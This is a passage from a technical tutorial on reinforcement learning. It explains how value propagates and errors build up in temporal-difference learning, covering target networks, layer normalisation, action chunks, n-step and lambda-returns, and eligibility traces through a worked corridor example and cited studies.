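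Prioritised replay uses a similar idea without a record of predecessors. As Lee and colleagues explain, it draws stored moves with larger TD errors more often. When the estimates all start at 0, this favours the move that brought the reward. But the learner usually recalculates a move's priority only when it draws that move again, so the priority of the move from s4 to s5 may not rise as soon as that move becomes informative.

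### When the critics are neural networks

A table can store an estimate for s4 as soon as s5 has one. A neural critic must also learn, from targets that are still changing, which features of its input predict value. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) analyzes this process mathematically.

The task has H stages with two actions at each, and only the last stage gives a reward. The agent observes d numbers at a time. The final reward depends slightly on whether the action suits a hidden pattern in that observation, and each earlier action slightly changes the odds of what the agent will observe next. Each stage has its own critic, a small network. The learner collects data by acting at random, takes one training step on all the critics together, copies them, and uses the copies to calculate the next targets.

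The last stage gets an informative update first. With H stages, stage h gets its first on update H − h + 1, so the first of five stages gets one only on update 5, as in the corridor. The last critic is still inaccurate when the critic before it starts learning from it, but its predictions can already be useful. Suppose it has learned the right pattern but predicts only a tenth of the pattern's true effect on reward. It will still rank observations correctly by reward, so the previous critic can learn which action tends to lead to better ones. Both critics then keep improving together.

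The targets use the value of the best action at the next stage. If the agent went on choosing at random, both actions at every earlier stage would have an expected reward of 1/2, so earlier critics that predicted the returns of random play would learn no preference between them. Q-learning's maximum creates a preference because it values each action as if the agent will later take advantage of a good observation.

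After K updates, the largest error of any critic is at most about exp(−cK/(Hd)), where c is a constant, plus errors from limited data and limited network size. This excludes any amount by which a critic misjudges both actions equally, because that would not affect its choice. The number of updates needed to reach a given error grows in proportion to both the number of stages, H, and the size of the observation, d. The errors from limited data and network size grow with K, so extra updates help only if the batches and networks are large enough.

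The setting is very restricted, and the error bound is less demanding for early stages than it looks. In this task, an action's effect on the final reward shrinks at least 96-fold with each stage further back. With five stages, the choice at the first stage changes the expected reward by less than two billionths, so a first-stage critic that assigns the actions equal value would have almost no error by this measure. To push the bound below the size of that effect, the number of updates would have to grow with the square of H and the amount of data exponentially. The exponential growth comes from how little early actions matter in the constructed task. It would not arise in the corridor, where continuing from s1 is worth as much as continuing from s5 when gamma is 1.

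## Target networks: stability, delay and stored value

Most deep Q-learners compute their targets with a target network, a delayed copy of the critic they are training. The delay can stop the critic's errors from growing without limit. It also slows the spread of value from later states to earlier ones and keeps old estimates in use after the task has changed.

### How a critic can diverge

Suppose a learner has to predict the return from always continuing in the corridor, with gamma = 0.9. The correct values are 0.9 for s4 and 1 for s5. Instead of a table, the learner uses a formula with two parameters, w and u:

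V(s4) = w and V(s5) = 2w + u

The formula can produce any pair of values, including the correct ones (w = 0.9, u = −0.8), but w appears in both values. If the learner raises w by 0.1 to increase its estimate for s4, V(s5) rises by 0.2 and the target for s4, which is 0.9 × V(s5), rises by 0.18. The estimate for s4 is then further below its target than before.

Updates at s5, where the target is the real reward of 1, can undo this if they happen often enough. If the agent that collected the data always continued, moves from s4 and s5 are equally common and the estimates settle at the correct values. If it instead exited at s5 nine times out of ten, the learner has ten usable moves from s4 for each one from s5, because exits provide no data on the return from continuing. If every update uses both moves, with step sizes of 0.1 for s4 and 0.01 for s5 to match that ratio, the errors oscillate,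 doubling in size about every 45 updates.

This failure needs bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data, a combination researchers call the deadly triad. Without bootstrapping, the targets would be full returns, which would not move. Without function approximation, the values would sit in a table, and raising the value of s4 would not change the value of s5. Data is off-policy when the agent that produces it behaves differently from the policy whose values the learner is estimating. Q-learning is off-policy by design, because its targets assume the best actions while the agent explores. With neural networks, bootstrapping and function approximation can be enough to cause the failure, as Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) point out in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*.

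### Two kinds of delayed copy

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) gave the DQN agent a second set of parameters, the target network Q⁻. The agent calculates each target as r + gamma × max Q⁻(s′, a′) and overwrites Q⁻ with the current critic after every C updates, with C set to 10,000. Between copies, the target for any stored move stays the same, so training is ordinary regression on fixed numbers.

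Other agents move the target network a little after every update:

target parameters ← tau × current parameters + (1 − tau) × target parameters

A soft-updated target network is a running average of past critics. With tau = 1 there is no delay, and with tau = 0.005 a change in the critic takes about 1/tau = 200 updates, on average, to reach the targets. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) describes the choice of C or tau as a trade-off between stability and recency.

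### Why the delay helps, and when it doesn't

In the two-parameter example, copying after every update is the same as having no target network. With C = 10 the errors still grow, at a bit less than half the rate they do without a target network, and with C = 40 or more they shrink. With 1,000 updates between copies, V(s5) gets very close to 1 during the first interval and V(s4) gets very close to 0.9 during the second.

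Fellows and colleagues explain this by treating everything that happens between two copies as a single update to the target network. Let D be the largest factor by which one ordinary TD update can multiply the error. Let F be the corresponding factor for fitting the fixed targets completely and then copying. Finally, let m be the fraction of the remaining mismatch with the fixed targets that survives each update. Over an interval of C updates, the expected change multiplies the error by at most:

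m^(C−1) × D + (1 + m^(C−1)) × F

Random variation in the data adds a further term. If D = 1.5, ordinary TD learning may diverge. But with F = 0.85 and m = 0.9, the bound drops below 1 once C reaches 28, so the error shrinks with each copy. As C grows, the effect of D on the bound disappears, leaving only F.

The result holds only if F is below 1 and the step size is small enough for the critic to approach its fixed targets. The step size must also not shrink to zero, because then the critic barely moves between copies and the learner converges only in cases where ordinary TD learning would. With a constant step size, some error always remains, though a smaller step size leaves less of it. The analysis also covers only the prediction of returns for a fixed policy, whereas a Q-learner's policy keeps changing.

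Fellows and colleagues tested the idea on a small problem that Leemon Baird constructed in 1995 to make off-policy TD learning diverge. With gamma = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01, the critic diverged when C was 1, 5 or 10 and converged when C was 500 or more.

Some problems fail the condition on F. If u is missing from the example, so that V(s5) is always 2w, each copy multiplies the error by about 1.29, however long the learner trains between copies. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) explains that a target network works on Baird's example because the formula there can represent any set of values, and gives another example in which a target network alone is not enough. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise concludes that target networks make learning steadier without changing where it ends up. Fellows and colleagues can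 force F below 1 by adding a penalty. The penalty is zero when the critic and its copy agree, so it does not change the final solution.

### One step per copy

If all the estimates for the whole corridor start at 0, only the estimate for s5 changes during the first interval, because the target for s4 uses a copy in which s5 is still worth 0. The estimate for s4 starts to rise after the first copy, s3's after the second, and s1's after the fourth. A reward that arrives on the hundredth move needs 99 copies to reach the first state, or about a million updates at DQN's interval of 10,000.

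A larger step size doesn't help, because an estimate's new value can't affect other estimates until the next copy. Updating the states in backward order doesn't help either, unless the method also rewrites the targets as it goes, as Lee and colleagues' backward method does.

Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) use this picture to derive an error bound for tabular Q-learning in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*. Each interval between copies performs one approximate Bellman update, so the expected error after a copy is at most gamma times the error before it, plus any error left from fitting the targets. With gamma = 0.99 and perfect fitting, the bound takes 69 copies to halve.

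The fitting error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the interval's length. Early in training, the estimates are far off anyway, so a rough fit is enough and short intervals save time. Later the fitting error dominates, so intervals need to be longer. Weissmann and colleagues prove that the best schedule lengthens them geometrically, by about 7% per copy if gamma is 0.9. In their experiments on a grid world and a simulated lunar lander, learning sometimes failed completely with short fixed intervals, was fast but then stalled with medium ones, and was slow but succeeded with long ones.

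The figure of a million updates assumes that training one state does not affect the values of others, but a neural network usually generalises. Even in the two-parameter example, the rewarded move from s5 raises w, and with it V(s4), before any copy takes place. A large network can do this for many states at once, so value may spread much faster than one step per copy. However, a state that merely looks like s5 will also gain value, whether or not it leads to the reward. The critics that Li and colleagues analysed cannot generalise between stages in this way, because each stage has its own network.

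Running averages also reduce the delay. In a table, each state adds an average delay of 1/tau updates, plus the 1/alpha that its own estimate needs. With tau = 0.005, the target network adds about 20,000 updates of delay over 100 steps, compared with a million for DQN. The difference is mostly due to the shorter delay at each step, and only partly to the averaging. DQN's copies are 5,000 updates old on average, and a running average of the same average age (tau = 0.0002) would add around 500,000 updates over 100 steps. This is half of DQN's delay because no estimate has to wait for the next copy.

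### Old values after a change

A target network also stores values learned under earlier settings. Suppose a Q-learner has mastered the corridor at gamma = 0.9, and an engineer lowers gamma to 0.5 just after a copy. Every target uses the new gamma immediately, but multiplies it by values learned under the old one. If the interval between copies is always long enough for the estimates to reach their targets, the estimates for continuing change as follows.

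| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| End of first interval | 0.365 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| End of second interval | 0.203 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| End of third interval | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Exiting gives a reward of 0.3. The agent therefore still walks the whole corridor from s1 throughout the first interval, although the best policy at gamma = 0.5 is to exit at once. With DQN's interval, this would last for more than 10,000 updates. If the engineer had set gamma to 0, the targets would have stopped depending on the target network immediately, and the old values would have lasted only until the critic unlearned them.

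A change in reward can take longer to work through. If the final reward fell from 1 to 0.5 with gamma still at 0.9, the estimate for s5 would adjust within the current interval, but the target for continuing from s1 would stay at 0.656 until the fourth copy, up to 40,000 updates later. With a running average the old parameters fade gradually. At tau = 0.005 less than 1% of their weight remains after 1,000 updates, although the critics that have since entered the average were themselves partly trained on old values. (An engineer who keeps a whole critic from earlier training creates a much longer-lasting version of the same effect.)

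Stale targets also matter when the task hasn't changed. Pleiss and colleagues followed DQN on four simplified Atari games and compared the critic's parameters with those of successive target-network copies. At almost 98% of the points checked between copies, the current critic was closer to the next copy than the copy in use was. An update that moves an estimate towards the old copy's target and away from the current critic's is therefore likely to be wasted. Their method samples more moves than it needs, then trains on those where the two targets agree best. This raised the median peak score on a set of ten Atari games by 38%.

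### Doing without the copy

Some recent methods stabilise the critic in other ways. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) use layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within a network layer to a standard average and spread. The two-parameter example suggests why this works. The learner diverged because V(s5) was twice as sensitive to w as V(s4). Dividing 2w + u by √5 gives both states features of the same length and makes V(s5) less sensitive to w than V(s4), so the errors shrink even with the lopsided data. For networks, Gallici and colleagues prove that TD learning converges with layer normalisation and a slight penalty on large parameters, if the layer is wide enough. In practice they needed the penalty only for Baird's problem.

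Their agent, PQN, has no target network and no large store of past moves, and learns from many copies of the environment running in parallel. On Atari it matched the median score of Rainbow, an elaborate extension of DQN, in about a fiftieth of the training time, though it needed somewhat more game frames. PQN beat the human score in 40 of 57 games and did worst in those that require a lot of exploration. Much of this performance may have little to do with the missing target network, because PQN's targets mix several backup depths and a version with one-step targets scored considerably lower.

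In *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning*, Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) removed the target network from DQN and changed nothing else. Average performance over training on 15 Atari games fell by 60%. When both versions had layer normalisation, it fell by 10%. So layer normalisation replaces most of the target network's benefit, but not all of it.

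They closed the gap by keeping a frozen copy of just the last layer. They placed a chain of output layers on top of the shared network, starting with the frozen copy, and trained each later layer on the one before it. With nine trainable layers, the last can reflect rewards nine steps beyond what the frozen copy contains, compared with one step for DQN's critic. The chain still moves forward by only one layer per copy, so value reaches further back at first but doesn't spread any faster in the long run. This version did 6% better than DQN with a full target network and used about half the parameters.

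Hendawy, Metternich and colleagues (2025), in *Use the Online Network If You Can*, keep the target network but use its estimate for an action in the next state only when it is lower than the online network's. This limits the overestimation that Q-learning's maximum would otherwise build up. Performance over training on the same number of Atari games was 18% higher than DQN's, and 24% higher with a larger network. Taking the higher estimate gave the worst results of the combinations they tried.

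Under this rule, decreases in value reach the targets sooner than increases. When the learner first finds the reward at the end of the corridor, the copy's estimates are lower than the critic's, so value still moves back one step each time the critic is copied. When the reward shrinks or gamma drops, the critic's new estimates are lower, and the targets use them immediately.

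## How errors build up along a chain of estimates

Target networks and layer normalisation can stop a critic's errors from growing without limit, but they don't remove those errors. A neural critic rarely matches its targets exactly, because its size, data and training time are limited. The error at each state then enters the target for the preceding state, so the updates that carry a distant reward backwards also carry errors.

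### From small errors to large ones

Suppose the learner in the corridor has gamma = 0.9, and its estimate for continuing always ends up 0.1 below its target. The estimate for s5 is then 0.9 instead of 1. The target for s4 is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate for s4 settles at 0.71 instead of 0.9.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value of continuing | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
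| Estimate | 0.247 | 0.385 | 0.539 | 0.71 | 0.9 |
| Shortfall | 0.410 | 0.344 | 0.271 | 0.19 | 0.1 |

If the learner correctly estimates the value of exiting, the agent at s1 compares 0.247 with 0.3 and exits, even though no estimate differs from its own target by more than 0.1.

If every update leaves an error of e, a state d steps before s5 has an error of e × (1 + gamma + … + gammaᵈ). In a long corridor this approaches e/(1 − gamma), which is 10e for gamma = 0.9 and 100e for gamma = 0.99. With gamma = 1, the error grows without limit, by e for each additional step from s5.

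For gamma below 1, e/(1 − gamma) is also the worst-case error. If E is the largest error in any value, every target is wrong by at most gamma × E, and fitting it adds at most e. So E ≤ gamma × E + e, which rearranges to E ≤ e/(1 − gamma). This holds for Q-learning too, because if no estimate is wrong by more than E, their maximum isn't either.

Errors reach this ceiling only if they all have the same sign. Song, Park and Lee (2026), in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, analyse a milder case, in which each update adds fresh zero-mean noise. If the noise has variance sigma², the mean squared error in the values ends up no larger than sigma²/(1 − gamma²). With gamma = 0.99, a typical error is then at most about 7 sigma, whereas errors of the same sign could add up to 100 times their individual size.

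These errors affect estimates of distant rewards most, because discounting shrinks the rewards' value while the errors accumulate. In a corridor of 100 states with gamma = 0.99, continuing from the first state is worth 0.37. If each update comes out 0.002 too low, the agent will instead take an exit worth 0.3 in that state.

### Why taking a maximum pushes estimates up

Q-learning adds another error by taking the maximum over estimated action values. Suppose a state has two equally good actions, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently of the other. The errors average zero, but at least one estimate is too high three times out of four. The maximum is therefore 0.05 too high on average. With ten such actions, it is almost 0.1 too high on average.

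This upward bias also builds up. If every state in a long chain has two equally good actions with errors like these, and gamma is 0.9, the bias in the values approaches 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. The bias is largest where actions are nearly tied. At s5 in the corridor, where continuing is worth 1 and exiting 0.3, errors of 0.1 never change which estimate is higher, so taking the maximum adds no bias.

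An agent that keeps acting can discover that it has overrated an action by trying it, but an offline learner cannot, because it trains on a fixed set of recorded actions. Many offline methods therefore keep the agent close to those actions. Another common remedy is double Q-learning, in which one network picks the best next action and another estimates its value, so an error that makes an action look best does not automatically inflate the target.

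### A low TD error can hide a large value error

The TD error measures how well neighbouring estimates agree, not how accurate they are. Along the agent's path, the return from a state minus the estimate for that state equals the discounted sum of the TD errors from there on, or does so on average if events are random. In the table above, each TD error is only 0.1, but their discounted sum at s1 is 0.410.

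Most TD errors can be zero even when every value estimate is wrong. For example, if all the estimates in a 100-state corridor are 0, the TD error for continuing is 0 on 99 of the 100 moves. Engineers can easily monitor TD errors during training because computing them takes only the critic and some recorded moves. To measure value errors, they need the true values, which they rarely have.

### The combination-lock experiment

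Park and colleagues measured both kinds of error on their combination-lock task, where the true values are known. The locks had 256 to 4,096 states, with two actions per state. Each move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and gamma is 1, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left. The states are in random order and the network receives each one as a string of bits, so it has to memorise the correct actions.

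The two DQN agents used networks of the same size and trained for five million steps. The first used 1 real reward per target and the second used 64. Each had the data that suited it best, which evenly covered single moves for the first agent and 64-move stretches for the second.

As the locks got longer, the one-step learner's success rate fell faster than the 64-step learner's. The two learners had similar TD errors, but the one-step learner's value errors were much larger and increased with distance from the goal. A larger network, a lower learning rate or a slower target network brought little or no improvement. The 64-step learner did much better with the default settings.

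Overestimation is probably not the main cause. Both learners used double Q-learning, and a wrong move usually sets the agent back many steps, so the two actions' values are far apart except near the start. The result may be partly due to value moving slowly along the chain. With a table in place of the network, a target tau of 0.005 would delay value by around 800,000 updates over the longest lock. That is a sixth of the training time, not counting the time each estimate needs to reach its target. Either way, the 64-step learner has an advantage because its chain has one sixty-fourth as many links.

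Park and colleagues acknowledge that one-step learning might still succeed with a much larger network and a very low learning rate. But they conclude that it scales poorly, because long tasks may demand too much computation and tuning.

### A billion recorded moves

To find out whether more data would solve the problem, Park and colleagues trained offline learners on four simulated robotics tasks. In one, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. In two others, a robot arm solves a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, and in the last it arranges eight cubes. Scripts performing random movements and manipulations produced up to one billion moves per task, 1,000 times more than usual. The researchers removed other difficulties, for example by giving the learners exact positions instead of images.

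None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Performance often levelled off well below 100% as the data grew. The methods generally improved with more data on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the data from the scripts were adequate.

The experiments also included nine changes that kept the horizon the same, such as networks with up to 591 million parameters, larger batches and five times more training. Several helped in the maze, but none worked well across all the tasks.

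A fifth of the way through training on a billion moves, the one-step learner reached 5% of its goals in the maze, while an otherwise identical learner with 50 real rewards in each target reached 82%. With the eight cubes, both learners were still at zero.

The cubes needed a different remedy. Even with perfect values, a policy has to learn which action suits each goal, and this gets harder as the goals get further away. Park and colleagues therefore also tested policies split in two, with one part choosing a nearby subgoal and the other working towards it. At the same early point in training, a split policy that imitated the recorded behaviour without learning any values reached 20% of the goals with eight cubes. SHARSA, their own method, combines a split policy with deeper value targets and also reached 20% at that point. Its two versions were the only methods to make real progress on all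 four tasks.

No method mastered all four tasks, and more data did not always help. Deeper targets also rely on the recorded moves being nearly optimal over short stretches. The researchers say their methods reduce error buildup but do not eliminate it.

### Action chunks

An agent can also shorten the chain by choosing several actions at once. In action chunking, the critic estimates the value of a sequence of h actions, and its target contains h real rewards followed by the value of the next sequence. If each update leaves an error of e, the total error can reach e/(1 − gammaʰ) instead of e/(1 − gamma). With gamma = 0.99 and chunks of 20 actions, the maximum is about 5.5e instead of 100e.

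The drawback is that the agent cannot react until the chunk ends. Suppose a random event at s3 sometimes removed the reward at the end of the corridor. An agent that chooses one action at a time could see this and exit for 0.3, but an agent committed to five moves would continue and get nothing. A chunk critic therefore undervalues states where reacting helps, however long it trains.

Song and colleagues try to get the benefits of both. Their method, Chunk-Guided Q-Learning, trains a chunk critic and a one-step critic, and pulls the one-step critic towards the chunk critic with strength beta. The agent chooses one action at a time using the one-step critic.

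Their error bound shows the tradeoff. With gamma = 0.99 and beta = 0.01, the part of the squared error due to noise falls by half, but the one-step critic can take on a quarter of the chunk critic's own squared error. With beta = 0.1, the noise part falls about twelvefold, and the share from the chunk critic rises to about 83%. (The bound also has a third term, in which the two errors interact.)

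On six groups of robot-arm tasks, the method succeeded 76% of the time on average, compared with 38% for a one-step learner and 57% for a similar learner that used only chunks. With four cubes, it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 17% for the one-step learner. DEAS, another chunk-based method, did better on two of the six groups. A learner that used four or five real rewards per target but no chunks averaged 35%, slightly worse than the one-step learner, so using more real rewards per target does not always improve results.

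On three groups of maze tasks, Chunk-Guided Q-Learning averaged 35%, below the one-step learner's 49%. These tasks involve walking, which requires quick reactions, and Song and colleagues think an unreliable chunk critic made the one-step critic's estimates worse. The method also needs a second critic and policy, and its results depend heavily on the hyperparameter beta.

### Divide and conquer

Chunks divide the length of the chain by a fixed number. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) shortens it much further by joining long stretches together. The method is for tasks where the agent must reach a goal in as few moves as possible and moves have no random effects. The value of reaching a goal is then gamma raised to the number of moves needed, so the value of a route is the product of the values of its two parts. With gamma = 0.9, the four-move route from s1 to s5 is worth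 0.656, which is 0.81 for s1 to s3 times 0.81 for s3 to s5. In the best case, each round of updates doubles the distance covered, so a route of 1,024 moves needs ten rounds.

The learner also has to find a good halfway point. If it tried every state and took the highest product, it would be maximizing over a huge number of noisy estimates, and overestimation could ruin the result. When Park, Oberai and colleagues tested earlier methods of this kind, the methods failed completely on most of the robotics tasks. *Transitive RL* therefore considers only points on the same recorded route and replaces the maximum with a milder preference for high estimates.

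These points are random, so a route may split very unevenly. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) always splits the route in the middle and trains on the shortest pieces first. If pieces of up to n moves take their values directly from the data, a route of H moves needs about log₂(H/n) levels of joining. A learner that uses n real rewards per target needs about H/n successive bootstraps. For H = 2,048 and n = 64, that is five levels instead of 31 bootstraps. The method also makes ordinary n-step updates, because joining pieces of one recorded route cannot find a shorter route that combines several recordings.

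Halving the route leaves the worst-case error unchanged. Joining the 32 pieces of a 2,048-move route takes 31 updates, whether the learner adds the pieces one at a time or joins them in pairs. If each update adds an error of e, the total can reach 31e either way. But halving requires far fewer updates in sequence, so accurate short-range values can propagate to the long-range ones sooner.

Jeon and Lee tested this on a version of the combination lock with many possible goals. With 2,048 states, an ordinary 64-step learner's estimates of long distances were off by 9.1 steps on average, under 1% of the distance. The new method's error hardly grew with the length of the lock and was about 1.8 steps at 1,024 states. When they kept the halving but no longer trained on short pieces first, the error at 2,048 states also rose to 9.1 steps, although training order had made little difference up to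 1,024 states.

They also report the percentage of goals reached on five robotics tasks:

| Task | One-step TD | n-step TD | Transitive RL | SHARSA | Jeon and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 3 | 78 | 79 | 42 | 93 |
| 20-button puzzle | 19 | 92 | 97 | 90 | 100 |
| 24-button puzzle | 13 | 53 | 51 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 0 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
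| Average | 11 | 49 | 45 | 55 | 64 |

Deeper targets alone account for most of the improvement over one-step learning. SHARSA's lead on the cube tasks again suggests that part of their difficulty comes from something other than the value function, particularly since these tasks are shorter than the maze.

In the maze, Jeon and Lee's method completed 24% fewer training steps per second than Transitive RL. It was also no better than ordinary TD learning when the extra updates used only one or five real rewards. It assumes that moves have no random effects, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

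### Why a large gamma is not enough

The one-step learner that reached only 5% of its goals in the humanoid maze used a discount factor of gamma = 0.999. Its objective gave rewards 1,000 steps away 37% of their full weight, but those rewards had little apparent influence on its behaviour.

An observer could easily mistake such a learner for one with a short objective horizon. In the 100-state corridor, an agent with gamma = 0.99 and a shortfall of 0.002 per update behaves like an agent with gamma = 0.98 and perfect estimates. Both exit at the first state. If each target includes ten real rewards and the shortfall per update stays the same, the first agent's estimate for continuing from the first state rises to about 0.36, and it walks the whole corridor even though its objective is unchanged.

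Errors can also make an agent look more far-sighted than its objective. With gamma = 0.7, continuing from s1 in the original corridor is worth 0.24, so the agent should exit. If every estimate for continuing is 0.05 above its target, the estimate at s1 is 0.38 and the agent continues.

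## n-step returns, lambda-returns and eligibility traces

Information about a distant reward reaches a one-step learner through a long chain of estimates, and each link adds delay and error. Including several real rewards in each target shortens the chain, which is why the 64-step learner did much better on the combination lock. A learner can also average over targets of every depth, and eligibility traces let it do this without waiting for the later rewards. If the estimates are in a table and the data come from the policy it is evaluating, these choices affect how fast it learns but not the values it ends up with. With function approximation or off-policy data, they can change the values too.

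### Targets with n real rewards

The n-step return is the target with a backup depth of n:

G(n) = r₁ + gamma × r₂ + … + gammaⁿ⁻¹ × rₙ + gammaⁿ × V(xₙ)

Here x₀ is the current state and xₙ is the state n moves later. If the episode ends before xₙ, the target is the full return.

Suppose every estimate in the corridor starts at 0 and the agent always continues. With n = 2, the targets for s5 and s4 include the final reward on the first pass. On the second pass, the targets for s3 and s2 use the new estimates for s5 and s4, so value reaches those states too. It reaches s1 on the third pass. In general, value moves back n states per pass.

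The saving is larger when the step size is small. With alpha = 0.1 and gamma = 1, the estimate for s1 first exceeds half its true value on pass 47 if n = 1, pass 27 if n = 2 and pass 7 if n = 5. This is because the value has to build up in five estimates one after another when n = 1, three when n = 2 and one when n = 5.

A larger n also reduces the influence of the starting estimates, because an error in V(xₙ) enters the target multiplied by gammaⁿ. With gamma = 0.9, an error of 1 adds 0.9 to a one-step target, 0.59 to a five-step target and 0.12 to a 20-step target. But the learner must wait n moves before each update, and its target includes the effects of chance events over all n moves.

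### Averaging over every depth

The lambda-return avoids choosing a single n. It is a weighted average of the n-step returns, in which each extra step of depth multiplies the weight by lambda, a number from 0 to 1:

G(lambda) = (1 − lambda) × [G(1) + lambda × G(2) + lambda² × G(3) + …]

The factor 1 − lambda makes the weights add up to 1. When an episode ends, all the remaining weight goes to the full return. With lambda = 0.8, the target for s1 weights the returns with one to four real rewards by 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.102, and the full return by 0.41. Setting lambda to 0 gives one-step TD learning, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo. Averaging over several depths also lowers the variance of the target, as *SACn* (2025) notes.

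The lambda-return can also be written as a sum of TD errors. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, go through the algebra. Let dₖ be the TD error k moves from now:

dₖ = rₖ₊₁ + gamma × V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ)

If we add d₀ and gamma × d₁, the two terms containing V(x₁) cancel, which leaves r₁ + gamma × r₂ + gamma² × V(x₂) − V(x₀). This is the two-step return minus the present estimate. Adding more terms gives the same result at every depth:

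G(n) − V(x₀) = d₀ + gamma × d₁ + … + gammaⁿ⁻¹ × dₙ₋₁

The error dₖ appears in every n-step return with n greater than k. Together, those returns have a weight of (1 − lambda) × (lambdaᵏ + lambdaᵏ⁺¹ + …), which equals lambdaᵏ. Therefore:

G(lambda) − V(x₀) = d₀ + (gamma × lambda) × d₁ + (gamma × lambda)² × d₂ + …

On the first pass through the corridor with gamma = 0.9, the only non-zero TD error is 1, at s5, four moves after s1. With lambda = 0.8, the target for s1 is therefore (0.9 × 0.8)⁴, or about 0.27. It would be 0 with lambda = 0 and 0.656 with lambda = 1.

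### Eligibility traces

The update for s1 depends on TD errors that the learner will not observe until later. Eligibility traces solve this problem by keeping a number for each state, its trace, which shows how much of the next TD error that state should receive. The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* describe this as a short-term, fading memory. After each move, the learner does the following:

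1. It multiplies every trace by gamma × lambda.
2. It adds 1 to the trace of the state the agent has just left.
3. It calculates the TD error for the move.
4. It changes every state's estimate by alpha × TD error × trace.

With gamma = 0.9, lambda = 0.8 and alpha = 0.5, the first pass through the corridor ends as follows.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace when the reward arrives | 0.269 | 0.373 | 0.518 | 0.72 | 1 |
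| Estimate after the update | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.259 | 0.36 | 0.5 |

Each estimate has moved halfway to its lambda-return, as if the learner had waited until the end and calculated all five targets. The learner updated every state with a single TD error and did not have to store the route.

The lambda-return and eligibility-trace calculations agree because they add the same products in a different order. A state the agent visited k moves before a TD error receives (gamma × lambda)ᵏ times that error. The lambda-return sums the errors that affect one state, while the traces distribute each error among all the states. *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (2020) shows this rearrangement line by line for lambda = 1.

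The rearrangement assumes that the estimates stay fixed until the end of the episode, but in practice a learner with traces changes its estimates after every move. Van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues (2015) show in *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* that ordinary traces then only approximate the lambda-return, and that the approximation is close only for small step sizes.

The difference can be large when an agent keeps returning to the same state. Suppose a state leads back to itself until the agent has visited it 20 times, and the episode then ends with a reward of 1. With gamma and lambda both 1, the trace builds up to 20. If alpha is 0.1 and the estimate starts at 0, the final TD error raises it to 0.1 × 20 = 2, twice the true value. Twenty separate updates towards a target of 1 would have raised it to only 0.88. Capping the trace at 1 prevents the overshoot but can also remove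 the benefit of traces. For example, if the learner uses a formula with one feature that is active in every state, capped traces behave like one-step TD learning for any lambda.

True online TD(lambda) adds two correction terms to the ordinary updates. After every move, its estimates exactly match those of a learner that redoes all the episode's updates from the start, using lambda-returns cut off at the present. This holds for any step size if the estimates come from a table or a linear function. The corrections at most roughly double the computation. With a table, they make no difference if no state recurs within an episode, so ordinary traces are already exact in the corridor.

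### Choosing a depth when rewards are random

Kearns and Singh, in *Bias-Variance” Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, derived a bound that shows how the best depth depends on the current estimates. Their learner works in phases. In each phase it collects M new trajectories from every state, and replaces the state's estimate with the average of their n-step returns. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the largest error before a phase is E, then with probability at least 1 − delta the largest error afterwards is no more than:

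(1 − gammaⁿ)/(1 − gamma) × √(3 × log(n/delta)/M) + gammaⁿ × E

The first term comes from chance variation in the n real rewards and grows with n, while the second comes from error in the old estimates and shrinks as n increases. For a starting error of 1, with gamma = 0.9, M = 3,000 and delta = 0.1, applying the bound repeatedly gives these values.

| Real rewards per target | After 1 phase | After 10 phases | After 40 phases |
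|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Kearns and Singh suggest reducing n during training, because large values work best while the estimates are poor and small values work best later. They find the same pattern for lambda. In their tests of n-step targets on a ring of five states with random events, larger values of n again brought faster progress but a larger final error, and a schedule based on the measured learning curves beat every fixed n they tried.

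The larger final error with deep targets is noise that remains because each phase uses the same limited amount of data. This noise shrinks towards zero for every n as M grows, so deep targets do not lead to different values. In the corridor, where nothing is random, deeper targets do not have this drawback.

### Why lambda = 0 is not myopia

When its estimates are in a table and its data are on-policy, a learner with lambda = 0 ends up with the same values as a learner with lambda = 1. It is easy to mistake for a myopic learner because it never uses a real reward from beyond the next move.

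To see why, suppose the estimates are already correct. Every TD error then averages zero, and so does any weighted sum of TD errors, so no choice of n or lambda will move the estimates on average. No other set of values has this property, because a round of updates to every state always shrinks the largest error. For n-step returns it shrinks by a factor of at least gammaⁿ. Daley (2026), in *Gated Q-learning*, gives the factor for lambda-returns:

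gamma × (1 − lambda)/(1 − gamma × lambda)

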